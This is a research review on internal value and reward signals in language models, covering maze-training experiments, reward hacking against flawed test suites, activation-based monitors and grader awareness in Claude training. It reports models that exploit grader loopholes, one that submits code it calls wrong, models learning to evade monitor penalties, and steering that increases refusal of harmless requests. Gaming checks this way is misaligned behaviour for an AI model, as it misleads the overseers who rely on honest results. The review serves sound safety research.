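On ordinary mathematics problems, confidence in a final answer and expected reward should be equal, so separating them requires a grader that rewards something other than correctness. For example, researchers could tell the model that an answer it believes to be wrong will be accepted. A value estimate should then be high, while confidence in the answer should stay low. The word-preference experiment is the closest Jiang and colleagues come to this test, since "accordion" is no more correct than "dolphin". Its results suggest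 a weak connection to learned preferences. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the confidence signals other researchers have found could be one component of a more general value direction.

Jiang and colleagues mostly studied one 8-billion-parameter model, and they acknowledge that constructing the axis in another reasonable way might give a different direction. They didn't test whether the axis comes from pretraining or from later training. The pretrained version of Qwen3-8B showed almost none of the patterns in the Chatbot Arena prompts, which suggests later training shaped what scores highly. But they scored both versions with an axis built from the later one, so the pretrained model could contain similar information along another direction.

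A related experiment suggests that part of the mechanism comes from pretraining. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a direction found in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B that caused backtracking when added to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but not when added to the pretrained model itself. The later training had given an existing direction a new effect. But that training was imitation of another model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

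Cheng and colleagues studied three models, two of which were trained with reinforcement learning. In those two, activations tended to lie further along the confidence direction at proposals where the model went on to stop, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the third, an R1-Distill model, the correlation was zero. Reinforcement learning might have strengthened the link between confidence and stopping, but the models differ in other ways, and in all three the direction correlated with the probability of reconsidering. Cheng and colleagues propose tracking the direction through post-training to find out.

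## Reward and punishment directions from maze training

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tested whether directions similar to the value axis exist before reinforcement learning or result from it. They used reinforcement learning to teach several language models a maze game, then found one direction in the activations associated with reward and another associated with punishment. They then tried both directions in the versions of these models from before the maze training. They conclude that reinforcement learning uses a representation the model already has.

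### A maze made of office supplies

Each square of the maze holds one of three emoji: a triangular ruler, a card index or a receipt. Stepping on a ruler earns a reward, stepping on a card index brings a penalty, and stepping on a receipt brings a tiny penalty. Han and colleagues call these tiles Gold, Mold and Path, but those words never appear in the models' input. The team chose emoji with no obvious good or bad associations because rewarding a model for something that already has bad associations, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. Any link between a ruler and something good therefore has to come from the training.

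In *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), each prompt gives the model's coordinates and the emoji to its north, east, south and west, but not the whole maze. The model replies with one letter for the direction to move. A one-letter reply has no tone, so the training can't reward a cheerful style or penalize a gloomy one.

The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The training method was a variant of GRPO, so nothing in the objective asked the network to estimate value.

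To get the directions, Han and colleagues averaged the model's activations over runs that ended on each kind of tile, giving a_Gold, a_Mold and a_Path. From each of the first two, they subtracted the average of the other groups:

v_Gold = a_Gold − (a_Mold + a_Path)/2

v_Mold = a_Mold − (a_Gold + a_Path)/2

Applying the same procedure to the model from before the maze training gives two control directions, u_Gold and u_Mold. These reflect how the model represents the maze when it hasn't been trained to prefer one tile to another.

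### How opposite the two directions are

After training, v_Gold and v_Mold were most opposed in a layer close to the output, where their cosine similarity was −0.947 (−1 means exactly opposite). The average over all layers was only −0.210.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, repeated the training with the released code and got −0.948 at the same layer, compared with −0.573 before training. The two directions became more opposed as the model's reward rose, and the figure leveled off after about 50 training steps. A second run used the settings in the original paper's appendix, which had one-eighth as many prompts per step. The figure reached only −0.694 and the reward was lower, so the effect seems to depend on how much the model has learned.

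The formulas themselves produce part of this opposition. With only two kinds of ending, each direction would be the other with its sign reversed, whatever the activations looked like. Han and colleagues included the Path endings to avoid this, but even with three groups the cosine can be strongly negative for uninteresting reasons:

| Arrangement of the three averages | Cosine between v_Gold and v_Mold |
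|---|---|
| All three equally far apart | −0.5 |
| Gold and Mold differ from Path by equal amounts in unrelated ways | −0.8 |
| Only Mold differs, and Gold and Path are identical | −1 |

The value of −0.573 before training is therefore close to what three equally different groups would give. The drop to −0.947 after training is a real change, but it could in principle mean that punished endings had become distinctive and rewarded ones hadn't.

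Measuring Gold and Mold from Path, as a_Gold − a_Path and a_Mold − a_Path, removes the problem, because these two differences can point in any direction relative to each other. Andy Han, the paper's first author, reports that they are also close to opposite. The Path average lies between the other two but off to one side, so the three form a triangle more than a straight line. This mostly answers the objection, although a single scale from bad to good evidently doesn't capture every difference between the endings.

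### Words of failure and pleasant emotions

When Han and colleagues applied v_Mold directly to the model's output, it promoted words for failure and impossibility. They also compared both directions with emotion concepts like those Sofroniew and colleagues had derived from stories in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that study, the main axis of variation among the 171 emotion directions runs from fear and sadness to joy and contentment. It accounts for 26% of the variation and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

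After maze training, v_Gold fell on the pleasant side of this line and v_Mold on the unpleasant side. This means that a model that had learned to walk toward rulers represented reaching one a little like it represents joy. The control directions showed little of this pattern.

The overlap is small, though. Williams gives the cosine similarity between the pleasantness line and the axis joining the two maze directions as 0.12. Two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.12 is unlikely to be chance. But only 1.4% of the axis's squared length lies along the line, so most of the difference between a rewarded ending and a punished one must be something other than pleasantness.

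### Correct answers and four steering tests

The directions also correlate with success outside the maze. On mathematics problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, activations lay further along v_Gold when the model answered correctly and further along v_Mold when it answered incorrectly.

A direction for confidence would also separate right answers from wrong ones, because models tend to be more confident when they are right. Han and colleagues sorted the answers into bands of similar confidence and compared right with wrong answers within each band. The difference remained, so they conclude that the axis tracks more than confidence. This conclusion depends on how well the bands capture confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that activations just after an answer explained stated confidence much better than token probabilities did, so answers with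 equal confidence on one measure can still differ on another.

For the steering tests, Han and colleagues added each direction to the activations while the model worked on tasks unrelated to the maze, and measured four things:

| | Push along v_Mold | Push along v_Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the text | More negative | More positive |
| Stated confidence | Lower | Higher |
| Needless backtracking | More | Less |
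| Refusal of harmless requests | More | Less |

The effects on confidence and backtracking match what Jiang and colleagues found with the value axis. The effects on sentiment and refusal suggest that the directions represent something broader than an estimate of whether the current attempt will succeed. A low estimate might lead a model to decline a harmless task, but there is no particular reason it would make the prose gloomier.

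The post *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* gives a reason to measure several behaviors together. Training could stop a model from sounding frustrated without changing its confidence or refusals, so its tone alone could be misleading. By that standard, four behaviors that all move in the expected direction are good evidence of a common cause.

The post also notes that the axis combines monitoring of success and failure with the response to failure, which includes refusing harmless requests and losing confidence in correct answers. A critic needs only the monitoring, which the tracking results address. The steering results concern the response, so steering could work through a component that has little to do with any estimate of success.

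Steering along v_Gold raises confidence whether or not the answer is right. This is what should happen if v_Gold encodes a value estimate, although the post counts it as a problem. Steering overwrites the estimate, so a model that relied on it would become more confident in its wrong answers too.

### The directions work in models that never saw the maze

The most important control takes v_Gold and v_Mold from the trained model and adds them to the original one, which has never seen the maze. If the training had created these directions, they should mean nothing to the original model, and adding them should do about as much as adding random ones. Instead, all four steering effects appeared. The directions also tracked correct answers in the original model. (The transfer makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and generally leaves most of the model's internal coordinate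 system in place.)

The effects also appeared in models that had only been pretrained, so they don't require instruction tuning or earlier reinforcement learning.

In the untrained model, however, the directions did not distinguish runs that ended on Gold from runs that ended on Mold. Training therefore linked the maze to an existing axis, so that the model came to treat a ruler, for example, as a success and not just an office supply.

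Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with the rewarded and punished emoji swapped, and the effects followed the reward. This rules out the explanation that the effects came from slightly negative associations with the card index emoji. The result also partly passes the test of following the reward actually given, because only the grader's arbitrary choice makes the ruler emoji right. The maze can't test the harder case, in which the grader rewards something the model has other reasons to treat as wrong.

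The results also held across model sizes, model families and training algorithms. They largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, replaced reinforcement learning, and this is hard to explain with an account based on reward. If imitating moves toward rulers is enough to link rulers with the axis, then the axis reflects what the model has learned to pursue, however it learned it. The word-preference experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports this reading, because the DPO they used has no grader that scores new answers either.

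Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found a similar division between an old representation and a new use for it. They built a direction from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, such as contentment and dread. They had models write about two "zones" with meaningless names, then reprocessed the same text with the direction added during the turns about one of them. They then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. After positive steering, five of the seven models reliably favored the steered zone, although the visible text was identical in every condition.

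In OLMo-2-32B, an open model with published checkpoints, this effect was nearly absent after pretraining, small after supervised fine-tuning, and emerged mainly during DPO. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that the valence directions hardly changed across those checkpoints, so preference training evidently taught the model to use information it already represented.

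### Whether the axis follows the amount of reward

Han and colleagues interpret the axis as representing "functional welfare", the model's estimate of how things are going for it, given what it is trying to achieve. They use "functional" to limit the claim to what the representation does in the model.

This definition is close to value, but value is a quantity, and the evidence so far compares only kinds of ending. A run that reaches a ruler in 5 steps and one that reaches it after 60 steps and two card indexes both end on Gold, but their total rewards are very different. Even before either run has ended, a run three steps from a ruler should have a higher value than one thirty steps away. When a reader asked whether the directions also follow a run's total reward, Han replied that this was untested, but expected them to separate high-reward runs from low-reward ones.

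Li and colleagues tested something closer to value, the reward still to come. In a smaller maze, where a wind always carries the player onto a tile worth +15 or −15, they fitted a direction to the difference between good and bad outcomes. They then predicted the remaining reward from the player's position, progress, the turn number and a measure of surprise, and calculated how much the direction added. The direction contributed about 3% of the variation explained by the full prediction before maze training and 38% after.

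Maze training also made the model rely more on the direction. In some episodes, a message announced, three steps in advance, where the wind would take the player, and the model moved differently after good and bad announcements. Removing the direction at three layers shrank this difference by 2% before training and by 19% after. Although the difference was about half as large in the trained model before the removal, the absolute reduction was about five times as large.

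These numbers qualify the evidence from steering. In the original model, adding the direction at its natural strength changed 3.8% of moves, while random directions changed at most 1%. Yet removing it hardly altered the response to announcements. A model without maze training can therefore respond to a direction that it makes little use of at those layers. The same may be true of the models that Han and colleagues steered before maze training. Steering along the axis had the right effects, but the models may not have relied on it much otherwise. Maze training seems to have made the direction influence the model's behavior even without steering.

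This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a value-related signal, but it comes from one training run. In the run with fewer prompts per step, the direction's contribution was only 9%. The direction also isn't exactly the one Han and colleagues extracted. And Li and colleagues calculated the remaining reward from the maze, without considering how the model would go on to play, so the result doesn't show that the signal depends on the policy.

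### The effect of an announcement

The announcements can also help distinguish value from prediction error. After the wind has blown and the model has read that its score changed by +15, a prediction error should depend on whether the model was warned, because a fully expected reward produces no error. The value of the model's position should be the same either way.

The direction fits neither pattern. Li and colleagues fitted it to announced episodes in the original Qwen3-4B. It separated good from bad outcomes with an AUROC of 0.83 in those episodes but only 0.58 in unannounced ones, even though the model had received the same explicit score message in both. A prediction error would show the opposite, differing more between good and bad outcomes in the unannounced episodes. Maze training narrowed the gap only slightly, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.65 respectively.

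The model seems to respond largely to the remembered announcement. In a version without score messages, Li and colleagues replaced good announcements with bad ones, and vice versa, in finished transcripts, leaving everything else the same. In the original model, this slightly reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes. Swapping the sentence about where the player landed removed only 18% of the difference, though the comparison is slightly unfair because that sentence gave only a coordinate, while the announcement named the tile. After maze training, swapping the announcement still removed 70% of the difference.

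### Good and bad in general

A simpler explanation for most of these results is that the axis represents good and bad in general, with the model's own success as one example of good. Maze training would then teach the model to associate rulers with "good". A push toward "bad" would make the text gloomier, and gloomy text in the training data probably contains more doubt and refusals. Han accepts that welfare could be only one part of what the reward directions contain.

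The findings on emotion concepts give some support to this view. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, whether the user's, a fictional character's or the assistant's, and they found no lasting record of the assistant's own state. Berg and Kaiser's steering worked about as well when the passages described another person's visit to the zone, and it equally shifted the model's predictions of what a third person would choose. Their direction seems to represent the zone as good for anyone, whereas a critic has to estimate how well this model's own attempt will go.

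Emotion concepts are also easy to decode. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story method with static word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it.

Those vectors were also enough to identify emotions in stories that never name them, although directions built from the stories did somewhat better than directions built from the emotion words alone. As *World Properties without World Models* suggests, some of the agreement between v_Gold and pleasant emotions may therefore come from which words tend to occur together in text.

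General valence explains the mathematics results less easily, since a wrong answer to an algebra problem scored lower than a right one even though it isn't unpleasant to read about. But "wrong" is still a kind of "bad". Williams argues that the existing experiments can't distinguish between a preference, a judgment that something is valuable, and a belief that a goal has been met, among other possibilities. The belief about the goal would be the most useful of these for a critic, while a general judgment that gold is valuable would be no use. Rewarding a model for writing the bleakest possible ending to a tragedy could separate an estimate of reward from general valence. As the ending got bleaker, the reward estimate should rise and the valence signal should fall.

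Jhaveri and colleagues rebuilt the welfare axis in Gemma 3 27B, checking only that it pointed the right way. Without steering the model, they had a simulated user repeatedly reject its answers. After four rejections of its answers to ordinary requests, a judging model rated its frustration at 4.6 out of 10, compared with 0.3 in matched conversations without rejection. Readings on the welfare axis shifted toward the punishment end, more than in any other setting. Readings from a separate desperation probe shifted most when a distressed user described a crisis without rejecting any answers. The welfare axis therefore behaved more like an estimate of the model's own success than the desperation probe did, although both shifted toward distress in every setting.

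## Predicting what a flawed test suite will accept

The maze experiments rewarded stepping on a ruler, an arbitrary choice that isn't wrong. To separate expected reward from correctness, researchers need a grader that accepts answers the model can recognize as wrong.

An early study, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), compared the feedback that probes recovered from tuned models' activations with the feedback from training. In models tuned with DPO, the probes told positive from negative feedback with at least 99.8% accuracy. This accuracy doesn't establish that the models represent the feedback itself, because a probe can succeed by detecting which kind of text earns positive feedback.

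### Training on a suite with loopholes

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a coding model from Alibaba, on about 3,200 competition programming problems. The reward was the fraction of tests in an incomplete suite that a program passed. The suite had three loopholes, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. The prompt contained only the problem statement. The researchers also ran a complete suite on the programs but did not use its results in the reward.

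The average score on the flawed suite rose to 0.86. On the complete suite, it peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of the model's programs were cheating, meaning they scored at least 0.8 on the flawed suite and below 0.1 on the complete one.

To track what the model was learning, the researchers put together a fixed set of problems with candidate solutions of four kinds:

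| Candidate solution | Score on the flawed suite | Score on the complete suite |
|---|---|---|
| Robust and honest | At least 0.8 | At least 0.8 |
| Narrow but honest | At least 0.8 | Between 0.1 and 0.8 |
| Cheating | At least 0.8 | Below 0.1 |
| Ordinary failure | Below 0.8 | Any |

The researchers showed every checkpoint the same set of solutions, so changes in the results come from changes in the model. The most important comparison for a critic is between the set's cheating solutions and its ordinary failures. Both can be equally wrong, but only the cheating solutions earn a high reward, so an estimate of reward should be much higher for them, while an estimate of correctness should be low for both.

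### Three abilities and when they appear

Beigi and colleagues measured three abilities, which they call PRIME when they occur together:

- judging whether a solution solves the task
- predicting whether a flawed grader would accept it
- explaining how it could pass despite being wrong

For each ability, the model received a problem, a candidate solution and a question, but no test results. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its replies from 0 to 5.

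The abilities appeared in the order listed. The measure for judging correctness crossed a threshold of 0.25 at about step 27, the one for predicting the verdict at step 47, and the one for explaining the gap at step 103. Sustained cheating, defined as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

The combined score, which is the share of cheating candidates for which all three replies earned at least 4, also predicted later cheating. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time, those with a high score cheated 37% of the time twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. But cheating rises with training, and of two checkpoints with the same cheating rate, the one with the higher score is probably further into training. A forecast from the step number alone would be a useful comparison. The same problem affects a reported correlation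 between the combined score and misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding.

Some of this knowledge may predate the training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller model from the same family recognized similar loopholes as cheating before reinforcement learning.

The best evidence that the model distinguishes predicted acceptance from correctness is what it wrote about the cheating candidates. At step 40, the model treated 82% of them as correct solutions in its reasoning and acknowledged that 11% were wrong. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. In one late example, the model wrote that its program didn't solve the problem, predicted that the tests would accept it anyway, and submitted it. A belief that the program was correct therefore can't explain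 the submission.

### What the judges scored

The first ability had supposedly emerged by step 27, but the same figures show that the model still called most cheating solutions correct at step 40. Both results are possible because the judges were instructed to score how clear and specific a reply was, not whether it was true. So a clear, detailed but mistaken argument that a cheating program solves the task could earn a 5.

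The measure of the second ability has the same weakness, because a reply scores 4 if it ties its prediction to a particular check or limitation of the grader, whether or not the prediction is right. The scores therefore show only that, from step 47, the model tended to discuss in detail what a grader might accept. Comparing the predicted verdicts with the real ones, especially on cheating solutions and ordinary failures, would measure the ability more directly.

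The questions also hinted that the grader had weaknesses. The verdict question was whether "a limited proxy evaluator" would accept the solution, and the gap question was how a wrong solution could pass. A model could answer both well even if it never considered the grader's weaknesses unprompted. There is some evidence that the model did consider them, because judges also found the abilities in the reasoning it wrote during training. But about a third of the loophole explanations it gave in response to direct questions were missing from that reasoning. Either the model could already explain those loopholes and left them out of its written reasoning, as Beigi and colleagues conclude, or the questions helped it work them out.

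### Directions in the activations before a reply

To look for the abilities inside the model, the researchers recorded activations at the last token of each question, before the model began to reply. The judges then scored the reply. For each ability and layer, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction between activations that preceded replies scoring 4 or 5 and those that preceded replies scoring 0 or 1. They did this at step 200, where high and low scores were both common, and applied the directions unchanged to the other checkpoints.

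On new examples, the directions predicted whether the coming reply would score at least 4, with AUROCs of 0.86 for judging correctness, 0.90 for predicting the verdict and 0.85 for explaining the gap. On held-out types of loophole, the AUROCs were 0.82, 0.86 and 0.81. Directions built from shuffled labels did little better than chance. The original directions also worked when the researchers left out the cheating solutions, which suggests that they don't just detect cheating code in the question.

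These AUROCs depend on what the judges' rubric measures, though. A value of 0.90 for the second direction means the activations predict how specifically the model will discuss the verdict. It doesn't mean they predict the verdict 90% of the time, or even that solutions likely to pass have higher readings than those likely to fail.

The signals appeared slightly earlier in the activations than in the replies, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. Beigi and colleagues think this suggests that the internal representation comes first. But the leads are only four to seven steps, and the two measures have different scales (a judge's score and a distance along a direction), so a small change in either threshold could remove or reverse the leads.

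Another limitation is that the solution is already in the prompt in these experiments, so the activations could at most contain an estimate of value at the end of an attempt, when estimating it is easiest. A model that uses predicted reward to choose between an honest approach and a loophole needs the prediction before it writes either program. The researchers had good reason to use fixed solutions, since a probe on the model's own programs might only detect which loophole it was using, but as a result the experiments don't test whether the model makes this earlier prediction.

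### Changing the grader partway through

Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when it was cheating in 40% of its programs, and continued training the copies with different rewards. They didn't tell the copies about the change.

Fixing two of the three loopholes shifted cheating to the third, which then accounted for 85% to 91% of all cheating. The model's explanations of that loophole became more specific 12 to 17 steps before its use increased. This is the best evidence in the study that something in the model tracks the reward actually given.

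After the researchers switched to the complete suite, cheating fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, while the combined score stayed near 0.73. They conclude that correct grading suppresses cheating but leaves the ability intact. That seems right, but the stable score is also evidence against treating it as a value estimate. Under the new grader, the reward for a cheating solution drops from close to 1 to close to 0, so an up-to-date critic should sharply lower its estimate. The correct answer to the question about "a limited proxy evaluator" stays the same, because the question concerns a hypothetical grader and not the one in use. Asking the model how the solution would score in its current training would have tested whether its predictions changed.

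When the researchers brought back the flawed suite after 80 steps of correct grading, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The retained ability could explain this, but so could the 3% of programs that still cheated. A model that has never found a loophole must find one by chance before training can reinforce it. But if GRPO samples eight answers to a question and each has a 3% chance of cheating, about 22% of groups (1 − 0.97⁸) already contain at least one cheating program to reinforce.

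With random rewards, by contrast, the combined score fell over 70 steps from 0.74 to about 0.15, its level in honest models. A critic would behave this way, because every solution now has the same expected reward. But the score requires three clear and specific replies about the same solution, so anything that made the model's replies vaguer would also lower it. Tracking the three abilities separately, along with ordinary coding accuracy, would help distinguish these explanations.

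### Removing the directions

Removing all three directions from the activations lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or ones built from shuffled labels. Coding accuracy, measured without the flawed grader, fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing a direction associated with coding success instead lowered accuracy to 0.44. Adding the three directions increased cheating.

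This is fairly good evidence that the model uses something along these directions when it cheats. It is weaker evidence that the model uses a prediction of the verdict, because the researchers removed all three directions together and the effect could come mostly from the one for explaining loopholes. The removal also reduced narrow but honest solutions and increased ordinary failures, so Beigi and colleagues describe the result as evidence about behavior that depends on the grader, not as a clean way to stop cheating.

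The increase in ordinary failures could also mean that the removal made the model worse at exploiting loopholes. A program counts as cheating only if it passes the flawed suite, so a failed attempt to use a loophole counts as an ordinary failure. In that case, the measured cheating rate would fall even if the model tried to cheat just as often. Counting failed attempts as well as successful ones would settle this.

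Results from other models suggest that a model can describe what a flawed grader will accept without taking full advantage of it. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters had combined scores of 0.10, 0.62 and 0.78, and their cheating rates rose with their scores, from 8% to 48% to 65%. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score, 0.82, but cheated only 48% of the time. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the behavior.

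### Monitoring cheating while the model writes

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) read activations while the model was writing. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on examples of reward hacking and one on ordinary instructions. At every token, a linear classifier on features of the activations estimated the probability that the text came from the hacking version. They averaged these probabilities to score the whole answer.

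They tested this monitor on versions it hadn't seen, whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers, its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that cheat with the share of cheating answers that get flagged. These scores depend heavily on how common cheating is. If 80% of answers cheat, a monitor that flags everything scores 0.89.

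The classifier's labels recorded which version of the model wrote a text, so it may have learned the general effects of the fine-tuning data as well as signs of cheating. In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose toward the end. This difference is useful to know when building a monitor, but the method does not connect the signal to an expected reward.

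In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built the value axis, labeled individual attempts instead. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, using prompts that encouraged it to pass the tests by any means, and had a judging model look for shortcuts in the final files. They kept one set of labels for attempted shortcuts and another for shortcuts that passed the visible tests.

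Where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained to detect attempted shortcuts achieved AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.998 when comparing responses to the same problem. Monitors trained on successful shortcuts scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at detecting attempted shortcuts. Most scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank failed shortcuts below honest work.

A good detector of cheating should give every attempted shortcut a high score, but an estimate of reward should give a low score to those that are going to fail. In the test data with editable tests, only 333 of 2,478 attempted shortcuts (about 13%) succeeded, so an estimate of reward should give most of them a low score. It should also give a high score to honest programs that pass, which neither kind of monitor does. Detecting cheating accurately is therefore not evidence that a model internally predicts its reward.

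A classifier that used only simple features of the finished files scored 0.985, and the best monitor that used only activations recorded while the model was writing scored 0.987, so the monitor's high score is not strong evidence of anything hidden in the activations. Monitors that read activations from an extra pass over the finished work scored slightly higher, at 0.990 to 0.998, but they take more computation. The main advantage of activations recorded during writing is that they are available sooner. The monitor that used them already scored 0.949 three quarters of the way through the model's final turn.

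Jiang, Li and colleagues also used a monitor as a penalty in GRPO, subtracting λ times its score from the reward. With λ = 10, cheating fell from 85% of passing programs to 1.5%, and honest passes rose from 8% to 31% of all attempts. With λ = 0.5, a version of the penalty had almost no effect, because a detected shortcut that passes still earns about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than the 0 for an honest failure. Unlike the models that Yeung and Ramaswamy trained on a probe's score alone, the model didn't learn to evade the monitor within the few hundred steps tested, though it did learn to evade a penalty based on word frequencies.

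Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built their directions from pairs of sentences that contained no code. The sentences in each pair differed in one idea, such as closing support tickets to raise a score versus closing them because the problem was fixed. The difference in activations gave a "shortcut" direction. They then trained two small models with GRPO and let them rewrite the tests. The shortcut direction separated cheating programs from other programs with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions such as formality and code style. A direction for awareness of being evaluated tracked cheating only weakly.

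Reinforcement learning hardly changed the shortcut direction. Versions computed before and after training had cosine similarities of at least 0.99, so the models apparently learned to cheat without changing how they represent shortcuts. Wu and Tang also used the direction to penalize cheating during training, which lowered one model's final cheating rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. They say they read the score at the last token of the prompt, but that can't be quite right, because all the answers in a GRPO group share a prompt, so their scores would be identical and the penalty would be zero. Presumably they read it from the answers, where the rewritten tests are already visible.

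Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, gave Qwen3.5-27B long programming tasks with corrupted tests that no honest solution could pass. They found a direction in the model's activations by contrasting moments when it decided to cheat with moments when it declined. Shortly before cheating, the activations moved erratically along this direction, in spikes more than in a steady rise. Limiting those spikes cut cheating from 27% to 3% or less, without significantly reducing the share of ordinary problems the model solved. But pushing the activations toward the cheating end also made characters in the model's short stories lie more often, so the direction represents more than a prediction about tests.

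The signal most closely connected to value may be the direction that *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes for tasks that are going badly. The researchers built it without any examples of reward hacking. Activations moved further along it when a message reported more failed attempts to fix a program, but not when the message reported a longer test run. The researchers conclude from steering experiments that this state drives reward hacking.

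A model that compared the values of its options would behave like this. If a loophole had a 0.5 chance of being accepted, the model would avoid it while an honest fix had a 0.7 chance of success, and use it after repeated failures had lowered that chance to 0.1. But a model could also behave this way without estimating the reward for either option, because it had learned from human writing that people under pressure cut corners. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell the model that the loophole no longer works and then steer it toward "going badly". A model that compares values should stop using the loophole.

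## Awareness of the grader in Claude and OpenAI models

Beigi and colleagues had to ask their model what a flawed grader would accept. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models on far more varied tasks, and researchers have looked for signs that these models take grading into account when nobody has mentioned it.

Three things are easy to confuse: knowing that a grader exists, knowing what it rewards, and predicting the score a particular answer will get. A model might know that another model will judge its code, and that this judge rewards detailed comments, yet have no estimate of whether the program it has just written will score 0.3 or 0.8. A critic needs that estimate, but most of the evidence from frontier models is about the first two.

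### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's main tool for this work is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation h at a single token and writes a short description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training makes this error as small as possible, on average:

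‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning, and its reward is the negative of the error, so it gets less reward when it leaves out something important. The trained autoencoders account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective does not require the description to be true, and the details are often false. Given a text about a dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighboring tokens. So a description like "the grader likely checks the formatting" is decent evidence that the activation relates to grading, but weak evidence that the model expects a formatting check.

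Researchers can also use the autoencoder to steer the model. They edit a description, reconstruct an activation from the original and another from the edited version, and steer with the difference between the two activations. In a toy setting, this changed which responses Claude Opus 4.6 treated as likely to earn a reward.

### Grader awareness during Claude's training

The most detailed results come from the *System Card* (2026), the report that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These two products have the same weights but different safeguards. The analysis used another version of the model, and Anthropic warns that the released version could behave quite differently.

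The researchers focused on coding environments (training tasks and their graders) and sorted them by the risk of "grader hacking", in which the model exploits a grader that is itself a language model. For each episode, they used the autoencoder to describe the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's output, and a judge looked for descriptions that mentioned grading. A Claude model then reviewed those descriptions, along with the nearby text and a summary of the episode and its environment, to decide whether the episode showed unstated awareness of the grader. It classified this awareness as nominal or exploitative. Nominal awareness means only registering that a grader exists, while exploitative awareness means considering how the grader will interpret the model's actions.

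Both types were much more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative type occurred almost only there. Most of the awareness was nominal, and the model's text almost never mentioned it.

Sampling 50 tokens per episode helps the method detect brief signals but also makes false positives more likely. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a grader at 1% of tokens, about 40% of episodes (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would contain at least one false mention. The review is meant to catch these, but the reviewer also read a summary of the environment, which may have influenced how much grader awareness the reviewer expected.

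As an independent check, the researchers built directions by comparing the activation at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" with activations at the end of longer versions, which added, for example, that a language model would grade the code's style. Activations from the high-risk environments lay further along these directions. Within those environments, activations from episodes that the autoencoder had flagged lay further along than the others. This makes it unlikely that the verbalizer's descriptions of graders were fabricated. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, detected no grader awareness, which Anthropic suspects is a limitation of the tool or of how the researchers interpreted its features.

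The autoencoder and the sentence directions both measure whether the model represents a grader and, to some extent, what kind of grader. Neither uses the score the answer later received, so neither can show that the model predicts that score.

Awareness also grew during training, mainly in the high-risk environments, and the nominal type grew more than the exploitative type. A separate monitor that checked only the model's written reasoning for references to nonexistent instructions also showed an increase, although it flagged far fewer episodes.

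### Steering against grader awareness

To test whether the awareness affects behavior, the researchers steered the model away from three of these directions in a sample of high-risk environments. They tracked three behaviors they believed the graders encouraged: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, pointing out its own good conduct, and stating that it had followed the user's instructions. All three became less common in the text meant for the user, and the part of the reward that depends on such behavior also fell. The content of the solutions seemed to change much less than their presentation, though the researchers didn't measure this.

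The steering result is good evidence that the model uses information along these directions when presenting its work, but it doesn't show that the model predicts its score. Training could have taught it a habit, such as declaring compliance whenever a task looks graded, and steering would weaken that habit as much as it would behavior based on expected reward. A more informative test would sample several answers to the same task and check whether the activations rank them in the same order as their scores.

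One of the three directions also came from a sentence about using "a style that explicitly exploits an LLM judge". Steering the model away from that direction might change its style directly, even if it doesn't change the model's awareness of a grader.

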